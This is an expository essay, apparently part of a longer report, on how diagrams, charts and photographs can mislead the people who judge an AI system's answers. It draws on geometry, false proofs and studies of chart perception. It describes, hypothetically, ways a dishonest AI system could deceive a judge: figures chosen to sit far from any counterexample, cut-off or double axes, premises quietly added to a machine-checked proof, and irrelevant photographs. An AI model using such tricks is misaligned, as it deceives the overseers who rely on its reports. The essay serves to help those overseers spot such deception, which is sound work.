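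The same strictness causes over-specificity, in which a diagram has to show some relation that the premises leave open. The premises about rural clinics leave open how the clinics that improved relate to those that sent reminders. Euler had no single drawing for premises of this form and used three. In one of them, the circles for "improved" and "reminders" are completely separate. A system could try to discredit the reminders by showing the manager only that drawing. The drawing is consistent with both premises, but the manager may conclude from it that no clinic that sent reminders improved, which the premises don't support.

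Showing all the cases would solve that problem, but sometimes every possible drawing contains the same false detail. Suppose hospital records cover four medicines, and four patients each took a different three of them, but nobody took all four. If each medicine is drawn as a circle, and an overlap means that some patient took all the medicines that overlap there, then any drawing that shows these four patients' combinations will also have a place where all four circles overlap, falsely indicating that a patient took all four medicines.

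This follows from a result known as Helly's theorem, which has a short proof. Mark a point P where circles A, B and C overlap, Q where B, C and D overlap, R where C, D and A overlap, and S where D, A and B overlap. There are two cases:

- One point, say P, lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Circle D contains Q, R and S, so it contains the whole triangle and therefore P. But P is also in A, B and C.
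- The points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say the diagonals are PQ and RS. P and Q are both in B and C, so the whole line PQ is too. Similarly, the whole line RS is in D and A. The point where they cross is in all four circles.

Oliver Lemon and Ian Pratt used this theorem to show that people who rely on Euler circles can reach false conclusions even when they draw the circles correctly. A writer can avoid this problem with the four medicines by stating only the four facts. A judge should therefore ask whether a relation in a diagram comes from the premises or from the geometry of a flat page.

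### What Euclid read off his figures

In geometry the drawing and its subject are both spatial, so constraints on the drawing usually match constraints on the subject. But a proof about all triangles comes with a drawing of only one. The philosopher Ken Manders studied which features of such drawings Euclid relied on. He calls a feature co-exact if it survives at least some small distortions of the figure. For example, a point inside a circle stays inside if the circle is drawn slightly unevenly, and two lines that cross still cross. Exact features, such as two lengths being equal or a line being straight, disappear with the smallest change. According to Manders, Euclid took only co-exact features from his figures and justified the exact ones in the text.

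Euclid's proof that an exterior angle of a triangle is greater than either of the opposite interior angles shows what he proved in the text and what he read off the diagram. He extends side BC of triangle ABC to D and sets out to show that angle ACD is greater than the angle at A. He marks the midpoint E of AC, draws a line from B to E, and continues it for the same distance to F. Triangles ABE and CFE are then congruent, so the angle at A equals angle ACF. This equality is an exact feature, so Euclid proves it from earlier theorems. He then reads off the diagram that angle ACF lies inside angle ACD, and concludes that ACD is greater.

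According to Manders, this restriction exists because people looking at a figure can agree about its co-exact features, whereas disputes over exact ones would never end. But a co-exact feature can still be specific to one drawing. For example, a perpendicular dropped from one corner of a triangle to the opposite side falls inside the triangle if all three angles are acute, but may fall outside if one is obtuse. A proof that relied on it falling inside would therefore fail for some triangles.

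Logicians have dealt with this in two ways. Nathaniel Miller's system FG requires a drawing for every arrangement that a construction could produce, and accepts only conclusions that hold in all of them. John Mumma's system Eu allows a single drawing, but a reasoner must derive the position of a newly added point or line from the rules rather than read it off the drawing. Avigad, Dean and Mumma's *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) presents a third system, E, and proves that it is sound and complete for constructions with ruler and compass. E replaces Euclid's figures with statements about points, lines and circles. For example, it permits the inference that a line through a point inside a circle must cross the circle. This work is good evidence that Euclid's use of figures was rigorous, but it does not show that people looking at an actual figure stay within the rules.

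### Two false proofs

A well-known puzzle seems to turn 64 squares into 65. It starts with an 8 by 8 square cut into two strips, one 3 units high and the other 5 units high. A diagonal cut divides the first strip into two right-angled triangles with short sides of 3 and 8. A slanting cut divides the second into two equal four-sided pieces, each with parallel sides of 3 and 5 that are 5 units apart. The triangles have an area of 12 each and the other pieces 20 each, for a total of 64. Yet the four pieces appear to form a 5 by 13 rectangle, which would have an area of 65.

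The pieces don't quite meet along the rectangle's diagonal. The long side of each triangle rises 3 units over 8, a slope of 0.375, while the slanting side of each other piece rises 2 units over 5, a slope of 0.4. The apparent straight line is therefore two bent lines with a thin gap between them, which has an area of exactly 1. If the original square is 8 centimetres wide, the gap is just over a millimetre across at its widest, so a thick pencil line will hide it. The argument breaks Manders's rule because it takes straightness, an exact feature, from the drawing. Working out the two slopes reveals the error, and so does asking why cutting and moving paper should change its area.

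Few judges would believe that 64 equals 65, but a system could use the same trick to support a less absurd claim and make the error much harder to see. For example, a 21 by 21 square and a 13 by 34 rectangle have areas of 441 and 442. The slopes are 8/21 and 5/13, which differ by less than 0.004. If the figure is drawn at the same size as before, the gap is less than a fifth of a millimetre wide. A judge could not see it in print, but could compare the two fractions in a few seconds.

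A second false proof concludes that every triangle has two equal sides. Take any triangle ABC. Draw the line that bisects the angle at A and the perpendicular bisector of BC, and let them meet at O. From O, drop perpendiculars that meet the line AB at D and the line AC at E. The usual figure shows O inside the triangle, D between A and B, and E between A and C. The argument then runs as follows:

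1. Triangles AOD and AOE have the same angles and share the side AO, so AD = AE and OD = OE.
2. O is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so OB = OC.
3. Triangles ODB and OEC are right-angled, with equal longest sides and one other equal side, so DB = EC.
4. Therefore AB = AD + DB = AE + EC = AC.

The first three steps are correct. If AB is 8 and AC is 6, then AD and AE are both 7, and DB and EC are both 1. But O is really outside the triangle, and E is on the extension of AC beyond C. Step 4 is right that AB is 7 + 1 = 8, but it also adds EC to AE to get AC. It should subtract EC, which gives 7 − 1 = 6.

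Manders's distinction does not catch this error, because whether E lies between A and C is a co-exact feature. The argument breaks the rule against assuming where a newly constructed point falls, which FG and Eu enforce in different ways. A judge can expose the error by asking for a proof that E lies between A and C, or by drawing a triangle with clearly unequal sides and constructing O accurately.

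Asking only whether the system has considered other cases may not be enough. The system could reply with a second figure in which O is outside the triangle and both D and E lie beyond the ends of the sides. AB and AC are then each found by subtraction, and they still come out equal. The proof would look more thorough but would still omit the one arrangement that occurs when the sides are unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on visual thinking calls unfaithful drawings like this one comparatively rare and usually avoidable with a little care. That is reassuring about honest mathematicians, but a system trying to deceive will produce such drawings deliberately.

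### What students accept from a graph

Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber, in *Mathematics majors' perceptions of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs*, distinguish two ways of reasoning from a graph. In a perceptual inference, someone looks at the graph of a particular function and concludes that it has some property, such as always rising. In a deductive inference, someone argues that any graph with one property must have another. For example, a curve that always rises and crosses the horizontal axis at zero can't cross it again. The researchers showed 90 mathematics students three proofs, each with one inference of each kind, and asked which steps would be adequate in an exam. The students accepted 22 per cent of the perceptual inferences for a real analysis exam and 31 per cent for a first-year calculus exam, compared with 69 and 73 per cent of the deductive inferences.

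Their caution about perceptual inferences is justified. Plotted at one centimetre to the unit, the function x + 0.01 sin(200x) looks like a straight line that always rises, because its ripples are only a tenth of a millimetre high, but it falls over a third of the axis. A dishonest system could choose a function like this, or a scale that hides the ripples. But the study doesn't show that students would resist the deception. Students judged what they would allow in an exam, and other research has found that students can be personally convinced by arguments they know are not proofs.

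In an earlier part of the study, 12 students wrote proofs themselves. One sketched a curve whose middle point was higher than both ends and based her argument on that. When she tried to put it into algebra, she realised that one end could be higher than the middle, and said that she had drawn the picture "in a way that tricks me". Translating the picture into algebra exposed a detail that was too specific, but she restored the assumption in the proof she handed in, with a mistaken "without loss of generality".

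Another student had to show that 3x² − 6x + 5 − cos x is always positive. He saw that a related graph supported this, asked whether he could use it, and then spent the rest of his time looking for an algebraic reason without finding one. In his written proof, he simply stated that the expression "is positive for all x". The claim is true, since the expression equals 3(x − 1)² + 2 − cos x, which is never less than 1. But someone who read only the proof couldn't have known that he had relied on how a graph looked. Banning pictures from an argument does not remove inferences based on how things look, and may make them harder to find.

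### Patterns that seem to continue

A diagram that shows the first few cases of a pattern can lead viewers to conclude that the pattern continues forever. In one example, a dot sits in a corner, and L-shaped layers of three dots, five dots and so on are added around it. Each layer completes a larger square, which suggests that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Relaford-Doyle and Núñez (2017), in *When does a 'visual proof by induction' serve a proof-like function*, showed a six-layer version to 24 students who had taken a course on proofs and 25 who had not. Among those who understood the claim, nearly everyone in both groups extended it to the first eight odd numbers. The interviewer then suggested that it might fail for some very large number. Among students with training in proofs, 17 of 22 strongly resisted the suggestion, compared with 5 of 16 among those without it.

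The trained students were right, because the picture contains the material for a proof. Moving a copy of the outermost layer one place up and one place to the right leaves exactly two gaps, so each layer has two more dots than the one before. But only 8 of the 22 trained students gave a rigorous argument from the picture, so at least nine strongly resisted the suggestion without giving one. Those students may have recognised a kind of pattern they knew to be reliable, or they may have been overconfident.

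We can't tell which from the experiment, because it included no false pattern. A suitable one comes from marking points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line, and counting the regions inside. One to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Drawings of these five cases would persuade many people that the maximum always doubles, but six points give at most 31. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article suggests that a person might properly generalise from a picture without an explicit check, provided that they would have noticed the fault in a similar picture that did not generalise. By that standard, students who trusted the dots were justified only if they would also have been suspicious of the circles.

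### Captions and famous names

A picture usually comes with words, and the words can change how convincing it is. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (2009), tested this on 56 research mathematicians and 58 students with a picture that supports Young's inequality. According to the inequality, if a curve rises from the origin, the area under it up to x = a, plus the area to its left up to y = b, is at least the area of a rectangle with sides a and b. Some participants saw only the picture. Others also saw a paragraph describing it, which the researchers had written to add no deductive argument.

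With the caption, 32 of 62 people judged that the evidence showed the claim to be definitely true, compared with 11 of 52 without it. The effect appeared among both mathematicians and students. To test whether the caption merely told people where to look, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the picture without a caption had arrows pointing to its important parts. The captioned picture was still more persuasive. The researchers suggest that mathematicians worry less about relying on a picture when the same information also appears in words. Another possibility is that the caption helped people connect the areas in the picture with the integrals in the formula, which arrows might do less well.

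Young's inequality is true, so the caption led more people to accept a correct claim, and the experiment does not directly measure how often people accept false ones. Still, anyone could write an equally accurate description of the misleading isosceles figure. If that description also made readers more confident, they would be more confident in an error without having any better reason to believe it. The result also makes it harder to compare pictures with words, because the picture with a caption was more persuasive than the picture alone, and no group saw only the words.

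In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether seeing a famous author's name makes an argument more persuasive. They used a picture that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. Research mathematicians rated its persuasiveness at 36 out of 100 on average when they saw no author's name, and at 53 when they saw Littlewood's. Two further experiments with mathematicians also found an increase. Students did not rate the picture higher when they saw the name, and many who left comments wrote that a picture is not a proof.

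Inglis and Mejia-Ramos also tested an informal written argument by Timothy Gowers that the digits of π somewhere contain a million sevens in a row. Naming him as the author raised mathematicians' average rating from 36 to 46, but naming the source made no significant difference to the ratings of formal proofs. They infer that an author's reputation matters when readers are still unsure about an argument after reading it. If they are right, an AI system with a strong record in mathematics could gain undeserved trust for any informal argument, drawn or written, and judges would be safer with an argument that leaves them no doubts.

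### Searching for a counterexample

The most direct way to refute an invalid inference from a diagram is to draw a counterexample, another diagram in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Hamami, Mumma and Amalric, in *Counterexample search in diagram-based geometric reasoning*, studied whether people without university training in mathematics do this. In their first experiment, 24 adults drew figures from written premises about points, lines and circles, then judged whether something true of their drawing had to be true. Participants whose first drawing was correct judged 96 per cent of valid inferences correctly, but only 80 per cent of invalid ones. People who correctly rejected an inference nearly always produced a correct counterexample when asked to illustrate their answer. People therefore seem to accept invalid inferences because they fail to find a counterexample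 and assume that there isn't one.

A later experiment gave participants the diagrams, which is closer to a judge's situation. For example, they might see a circle and a line crossing it from a point outside, and have to say whether any line through that point must cross the circle. The answer is no, because the line could rotate around the point until it missed the circle. Each invalid problem had two versions, one in which a small change to the diagram was enough to produce a counterexample and one that needed a large change. The 33 participants answered 73.5 per cent of the invalid problems correctly when a small change was enough and 64.4 per cent when a large one was needed.

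Both versions satisfied the same premises, so the choice of drawing alone raised the error rate on invalid inferences by about nine percentage points. An AI system could therefore lead a judge to accept a false conclusion by picking the figure furthest from any counterexample, even though every line in it would be accurate. The experiment was small, gave people only ten seconds to answer, and had no text-only version, so it does not show that diagrams are worse than text in this respect. It does suggest that a judge could guard against the problem by asking for several very different drawings of the same premises, or by trying to move each part of the figure as far as the premises allow.

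### A picture beside a machine-checked proof

A computer can now do much of this checking. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can verify every step. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) describes a version of system E in Lean that allows for the steps Euclid took from his figures. In *MechGeo* (2026), AI agents translate geometry problems into Lean and then prove them. The system has produced checked proofs for 44 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These proofs establish the theorems as written in Lean, even if an accompanying picture is misleading.

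The remaining risk is that the theorem in Lean differs from the claim the judge has in mind. *MechGeo* identifies this as a particular difficulty in geometry, where the meaning of a problem depends on its text, figures and conventions together. Problems often don't state the order of points on a line or explicitly exclude degenerate figures, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line. Whoever writes the Lean version has to add these conditions, and doing so can change the theorem.

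A system could add two premises to the isosceles argument: that D lies between A and B, and that E lies between A and C. The conclusion that AB = AC then follows, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. The system could show the judge the usual figure, the claim that every triangle is isosceles, and a certificate that the proof has passed. The certificate would be accurate, but the theorem applies only to triangles that already have two equal sides. The figure would not reveal the extra premises, because it shows D and E where those premises place them.

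The software in *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* can test whether two formal statements are logically equivalent, which would expose the added premises if a correct version already existed for comparison. Otherwise the judge, or someone the judge trusts, has to read the formal statement. That is far less work than checking the proof, but it means reading text. The proof may also use algebra, as parts of *MechGeo*'s proofs do, and then the figure beside it might not show why the theorem is true.

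## How far charts of true data mislead their readers

Charts of data depend on conventions rather than on a list of inference rules like the one Shin wrote for Venn diagrams. Readers expect a taller bar to mean a larger number, time to run from left to right, and equal distances along an axis to mean equal amounts. Lo, Gupta and colleagues, in *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), argue that a chart becomes misleading when it breaks such an expectation without telling the reader, much as a speaker causes misunderstanding by breaking a convention of conversation. A designer can break these conventions without changing any of the data.

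### Distortions that leave the numbers alone

If a chart shows the values 50 and 52 as bars on an axis that starts at 48, the bars are 2 and 4 units high. The second bar looks twice as large as the first, although its value is only 4 per cent larger. In a 1983 book on statistical graphics, Edward Tufte proposed measuring such exaggeration by a "lie factor", the size of the change in the drawing divided by the size of the change in the data. Here the height of the bars increases by 100 per cent and the data by 4 per cent, so the lie factor is 25.

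For bars, the lie factor is a/(a − c), where a is the first value and c is where the axis starts. If the first value is 50, starting the axis at 40 gives a lie factor of 5, and starting it at 49.5 gives 100. In the hospital chart, the axis starts at 12 and the first value is 12.4, so the lie factor is 31 and a fall of 2.4 per cent looks like a fall of 75 per cent. A system that draws its own charts can therefore produce almost any exaggeration by changing one number, even if it prints that number openly on the axis.

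Some cut-off axes help readers, though. On a bar chart that starts at zero degrees Celsius, the bar for a body temperature of 40 is only 8 per cent taller than the bar for 37, so the reader may miss a serious fever. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, give examples of both helpful and harmful cut-off axes, and see no sharp line between deceptive and truthful ones. A chart with a lie factor of 1 is drawn in proportion to its numbers, but it can still make a difference look less important than it is.

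Turning a chart's axis upside down can reverse its message. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) describes a 2014 chart of gun deaths in Florida whose vertical axis ran downwards. Deaths appeared to plunge after the state passed its "Stand Your Ground" law in 2005, when they rose. Whether such a chart misleads depends on the question, because a reader can correctly look up the number of deaths in a given year but may get the trend backwards.

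A chart with two vertical axes can also reverse a comparison. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) describes a chart of COVID-19 cases in Kansas. Its axis for counties with mask mandates ran from 15 to 25 cases per 100,000 people, and its axis for counties without them ran from 4 to 14. A rate of 20 in the first group would therefore appear lower on the chart than a rate of 12 in the second. The counties with mandates had higher case rates, but their line was lower. Someone posted the chart online to argue for masks, apparently without noticing the difference in scale.

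On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second increase is a hundred times larger. This helps readers compare growth rates, but those who expect an ordinary scale may mistake exponential growth for linear growth.

Drawing quantities as solid objects can exaggerate the differences between them. If a designer doubles a cube's height to show a doubled value, its width and depth double too, and its volume grows eightfold. Perspective also makes the nearest objects look larger. Stacked charts, which pile one quantity on another, hide changes in the upper layers. Suppose missed appointments at one clinic rise from 10 to 20, while those at a second clinic, stacked on top, fall from 10 to 8. The upper edge of the second layer climbs from 20 to 28 even as the layer gets thinner. Even Ge and colleagues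 found stacked charts ambiguous. While they were writing their test, one of them took a layer's value from its upper edge and another took it from the layer's thickness.

### What readers get wrong

Pandey and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, tested four deceptive charts on people recruited online. They separated charts that exaggerate or understate a true message from charts that reverse it. For a judge, a chart that reverses the message supports a wrong answer directly, while the other kind does so only when the answer depends on the size of a difference. CMS.633's *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?*, a student commentary on the experiment, lists the distortions as a cut-off axis, an inverted axis, values shown as areas, and a line chart with altered proportions. The commentary reports that the line chart had the largest effect and calls this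 plausible, since it is easier to imagine the missing part of an axis than to picture a stretched line at its proper width. This evidence is second-hand, but it points to a real difficulty in detecting a stretched chart, since every label can be correct and no single width is the right one.

Ge and colleagues tested how well people read misleading charts in general by asking 497 adults in the United States 15 questions about sound charts and 15 about misleading ones. All the charts were on invented topics, so nobody could answer from memory. Participants answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly when the charts were sound, but only 39 per cent when they were misleading. The wrong options included at least one that a person would choose after missing the distortion. On at least 40 of the 49 questions that the researchers went on to examine, people who answered wrongly picked such an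 option more often than they would have by guessing randomly among the wrong options. The charts, rather than carelessness, therefore seem to have caused most of the errors.

Part of the gap, however, comes from which data a chart includes rather than how it is drawn. Ge and colleagues tested 11 kinds of misleading design, including cherry-picking, which means showing only part of the relevant data. One of the hardest was what they call missing normalization. In one question, a map shows the number of confirmed infections in each region, and the reader has to say which region had the most per 1,000 people. The correct answer is that the map doesn't provide enough information, and neither would a sentence that listed the same totals without the populations.

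The test also included charts whose title or printed numbers contradicted the picture. One showed a rising number of tourists under a title that announced a decrease. Of 141 people, 134 correctly said that the number was rising, and most of them had not noticed the title at first. A judge who reads a chart this way might also miss a caption that contains an important qualification. But when the slices of a pie chart did not match the percentages printed on them, most people went by the percentages. Asked whether a phone brand labelled 40 per cent held more than half the market, 86 of 124 people said no, 22 followed the oversized slice and said yes, and only 16 chose the intended answer, that the chart was too inconsistent to tell. Printed values may therefore weaken a false visual impression when the question is about a value.

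Another test, CHARTOM, offers a closer comparison because each question comes with both a sound chart and a misleading one. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) reports that people scored 89 per cent on average with the sound versions and 49 per cent with the misleading ones. Scores varied widely around that average, with people correctly answering 16.1 per cent of the questions about double axes and 91.5 per cent of those about values shown as areas. The lie factor is therefore a poor guide to whether a chart will fool people. Doubling a square's width and height to show a doubled value gives a lie factor of 3, yet people seem to cope well with areas, at least in this test.

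In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) tested misleading charts made by AI. They divided 48 people into two groups. In the first round, both groups saw sound charts and performed about equally well. In the second, one group saw more sound charts and the other saw misleading ones.

| Test | Correct with sound charts | Correct with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 80% | 39% |
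| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% |
| Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues | 88.3% | 71.9% |

The share of wrong answers in the AI experiment rose from 11.7 to 28.1 per cent. All the charts were faithful to the underlying data, and a careful reader could still have worked out the right answer from them. That may help to explain why accuracy fell less than in the test by Ge and colleagues, where some charts had to leave the question open, but the questions and participants differed too. The result matters because an AI system defending an answer could likewise choose a distortion to suit the question. But it does not show that charts are more exploitable than text, because Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues had no group that read the same data in sentences. They also deliberately removed the surrounding text and source that a judge would normally see.

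These tests also differ from judging an argument because the participants had to find an answer themselves, whereas a judge usually starts with the system's answer and decides whether to accept it. Seeing the system's answer first could make a judge look for flaws, or it could make the misleading reading seem even more natural.

### Warnings to readers

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies of bar graphs with cut-off axes. People judged the differences between the bars to be larger when the axis was cut off, even after the researchers had taught them about the effect. Across the studies, 83.5 per cent of participants showed this effect. Skill at reading graphs did not predict how strongly a person would respond. Doctoral students in quantitative subjects and in the humanities were both susceptible, although the quantitative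 students were slightly more resistant when they had received no warning.

Correll and colleagues also tested charts that visibly marked the missing part of the axis, but cutting the axis still made the difference look larger. In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) let people see the same bars on a full axis as well. This could reduce the exaggeration, but only when the two views were shown in a particular order.

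On this evidence, first impressions survive closer reading, a point on which defenders and critics of pictures disagreed. But *To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) found that a cut-off axis had little or no effect when people compared bars or estimated the difference between them. The results are compatible because the experiments asked people to do different things. People can rate a difference as small or large from the look of the bars, but to estimate it they need to read the axis, which is accurate.

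If that explanation is right, the wording of the judge's task matters more than a warning. A hospital manager who is asked "Have the reminders made a big difference?" may rate the bars by eye. To answer "By how many percentage points did the rate fall?", the manager would have to read the axis, where the answer is 0.3. An organisation that relies on human judges could require them to write down such a number before giving a verdict. None of these experiments tested this with charts from an AI system, and it would be less useful for double axes or stacked layers, where readers may not know which numbers to use. Software that detects misleading charts might help there.

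Ratings like those in the studies by Yang and colleagues also have no correct value. A person who calls a difference of 2 points "large" has not made a factual error, and may be right if the points represent deaths. The experiments show that drawing the same data differently changes the rating. This makes a chart exploitable when a verdict depends on the rating, but a changed rating is weaker evidence of deception than a wrong answer to a factual question.

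### Sound charts and selected facts

Lisnic and colleagues studied how people use charts, rather than starting from known tricks. They collected 9,958 English-language Twitter posts about COVID-19 that contained relevant charts, all from May 2020 to September 2021. Four people first rated how deceptive 400 of the posts were, but they hardly agreed. The researchers therefore looked at the text of each post and counted a chart as misleading when the poster used it to support an opinion and made a reasoning error in doing so.

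Only 12 per cent of the posts contained a chart that broke a common design rule. Surprisingly, such charts were no more common in the misleading posts (11 per cent) than in the rest (13 per cent). Double axes appeared in 5.4 per cent of posts, areas or 3D shapes in 5.0 per cent, cut-off axes in 1.2 per cent and inverted axes in 0.6 per cent. The Visualization Design Lab (2023), to which several of the researchers belong, adds that a visual trick led the person posting to misread the chart in less than 1 per cent of cases.

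The errors lay in what people chose to show and what they inferred from it. One post showed that the United States had more cases in the summer of 2021, after vaccination had begun, than in the summer of 2020, and its author concluded that the vaccines had failed. The chart left out the sharp fall in cases in early 2021. Another post said that Iceland, with its high vaccination rate, had 119 times as many cases as Nigeria, but didn't mention that Iceland was doing more than 200 times as many tests per person.

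A third chart came from an official report on an outbreak in Massachusetts, in which most of the infected people were vaccinated. One user concluded that vaccinated people were "super-spreaders", but the chart doesn't show this. If 900 of a town's 1,000 people are vaccinated, and 5 per cent of the vaccinated and 20 per cent of the unvaccinated fall ill, there will be 45 vaccinated cases and 20 unvaccinated ones. About 69 per cent of the cases are then vaccinated, although vaccination has cut the risk to a quarter. Even a chart whose bars start at zero and are in proportion can mislead readers if it leaves out the share of the population that is vaccinated. The official report included a warning about this in its text, but the chart circulated without it. Lisnic and colleagues recommend drawing such context into the chart itself, for example by showing the vaccinated share.

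These findings seem to contradict an earlier survey by Lo and colleagues of charts that people had labelled as misleading. According to Lisnic and colleagues, 57 per cent of those charts had problems of design or perception, and only 7 per cent drew the data faithfully but had a misleading message. The results probably differ because the two groups found their charts in different ways. A search for "misleading chart" returns tricks that people recognise and enjoy pointing out, and people are less likely to give that label to a chart that misleads by leaving something out.

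The Twitter posts do not establish that drawing tricks are harmless, because counting posts measures how common a trick is rather than how well it works. The researchers could see how a poster interpreted a chart, but not what readers silently took from it. Most of the charts were also screenshots from governments, news organisations and data websites, whose designers usually follow the rules of chart design. An AI system can instead draw its own chart for the purpose. Lisnic and colleagues suggest that even a deliberate deceiver might prefer a sound chart, because a distorted one still contains the true values, so somebody can read them off and expose the trick. They offer this as speculation, and it assumes that somebody other than the chart's author can reply.

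### Which part of the danger is visual

Sentences can mislead through the same selective reasoning. Suppose a medicine raises the risk of a rare illness from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A system arguing against the medicine can truthfully write that it "doubled" the risk. The judge may picture a serious danger, although only one more person in 10,000 falls ill. A bar chart with an axis starting at zero would have a lie factor of 1, but it would not correct this impression because the second bar would be twice as tall as the first. Text can convey the scale by giving both risks in full, and a picture can do so with two panels of 10,000 dots each, with one dot coloured in the first and two in the second.

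Putting a chart's data in a table is a practical way to separate the two kinds of danger. If the false impression disappears, the drawing caused it. To help AI models with misleading charts, Tonglet and colleagues had three models from 2024 copy the values into a table, then had a language model answer from the table alone. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by between 15.4 and 19.6 percentage points. The table removed cut-off and inverted axes but could not repair a misleading order of items, which carried over into the rows. Copying also introduced mistakes, which made two of the models do worse on sound charts. A human judge would do better to ask the system for the original numbers than to have someone read them off the picture. The experiment did not include human readers, so how much a table would help them is an open question.

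By this test, the danger specific to charts is mostly a false sense of size or direction. Cut-off, inverted and double axes produce it, as do unexpected logarithmic scales, perspective and stacked layers. Words such as "soared" and "plunged" are a rough equivalent in text, since they can exaggerate a small change when the writer leaves out the figures. Unlike a cut-off axis, though, such words are claims that an opponent can quote. Experimenters have measured how much distorted charts sway readers, but none of the tests described here compared a cut-off axis with a word like "plunged", so they can't show which exaggerates more.

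Cherry-picked dates, missing comparison groups and totals without population sizes remain when a table or paragraph replaces the chart, so banning charts would not protect a judge against them. These flaws might still mislead judges more in one form than another, for instance if a sound chart lends credibility to the claim beside it.

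## Whether a picture persuades by being there

Even an accurate chart could mislead a judge if people find a claim more believable just because a picture is beside it. Psychologists have looked for this effect using graphs that repeat a number from the text, brain scans, and photographs that show a claim's subject but have no bearing on whether the claim is true. If such pictures make judges more likely to accept an answer without giving them any new reason to, an AI system could use them to support wrong answers as easily as right ones.

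### A graph beside a claim about a drug

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Blinded with Science* (2014), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University. Participants read a claim about how well a new drug worked, and some also saw a simple graph showing the same information. The newspaper Dawn (2014) reported that 67 per cent of those who read only the text believed the claim, compared with 97 per cent of those who also saw the graph. The broadcaster KPBS (2014) reported that, in a related test, people who saw the drug's chemical formula expected it to work two hours longer than people who did not.

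Tal and Wansink attributed the effect to people associating graphs and formulas with science. They reported that the graph had not helped readers understand the claim or remember the percentage in it. According to Lab Online's *Sometimes a graph is just a graph*, the people most confident in the drug were those who saw the graph and agreed with the statement "I believe in science". If this explanation is right, scientific-sounding words should also persuade people. In The Jury Expert's *Looks like science, must be true* (2015), Tal and Wansink describe an earlier experiment on unproven supplements such as shark cartilage. People rated the products as more beneficial when the descriptions included terms they could not understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor".

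Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen suspected that the graph had instead helped people judge how well the drug worked. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017), they report four replications with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less so. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably by very little, and it clearly helped understanding more than persuasion. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study.

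Dragicevic and Jansen acknowledge that a redundant graph may persuade people under conditions they did not test. But they looked for the effect four times, and a general gain of 30 percentage points would have been hard to miss. There is little reason to expect an AI system to win over many judges just by adding a graph.

### Brain scans

Research on brain images has a similar history. In *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007), 156 students each read three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. One article argued that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobe. That doesn't follow, since two activities can use the same part of the brain without either improving the other. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The images and graphs only repeated what was in the text.

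In the first experiment, students thought an article's faulty reasoning made more sense when the article had a brain image. A bar graph made the article seem better written but not better reasoned, so adding just any picture was not enough. In a second experiment, students rated the reasoning higher with a brain image than with an equally colourful map of brain activity, although the difference was significant only by a one-sided test. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with its conclusion. The first experiment matters most for exploitability because it tested faulty arguments.

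Because other researchers had trouble reproducing the third experiment, Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten replications with 1,971 people (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. Only one of the ten replications found a significant effect by itself, and it had 68 participants.

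To test whether the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since the original study, Michael and colleagues also repeated a 2008 experiment in which people found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included some neuroscience. They found the same effect. The neuroscience wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or 6.7 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 2.4 per cent for the brain image.

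Words did more than a picture here to make a claim convincing. But the comparison is not a fair one, because the participants answered different questions about different material. The article with the brain image also already contained neuroscience, so the image may have had little to add. Studies of jurors fit the same pattern. Hook, who reviewed this research with Martha Farah, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that jurors may find neuroscientific testimony especially convincing, but that brain images add little to it.

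### Photographs that prove nothing

The evidence is better for ordinary photographs. In 2012, Eryn Newman and colleagues asked people to judge trivia claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". According to *The truthiness of visual evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013), people were more likely to believe this claim when it appeared with a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts. The researchers call the effect "truthiness", a word they took from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

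Photographs probably don't persuade by hinting at the answer. In another of the 2012 experiments, some participants judged whether celebrities were alive, and others judged whether the same celebrities were dead. A photograph of the celebrity at work made people more likely to answer "true" to either claim. A system could therefore use the same photograph to support opposite answers.

The 2012 team also compared photographs with written descriptions. The description of an unfamiliar politician, for example, gave his sex, race and hair, and included the words "political leader" and "podium". The descriptions increased "true" answers by about as much as the photographs did. With only 54 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that irrelevant detail can make a claim more believable whether the detail is in a picture or in text.

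Psychologists have two main explanations. A related photograph may make a claim easier to think about, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Or people may search the picture for support. One participant accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

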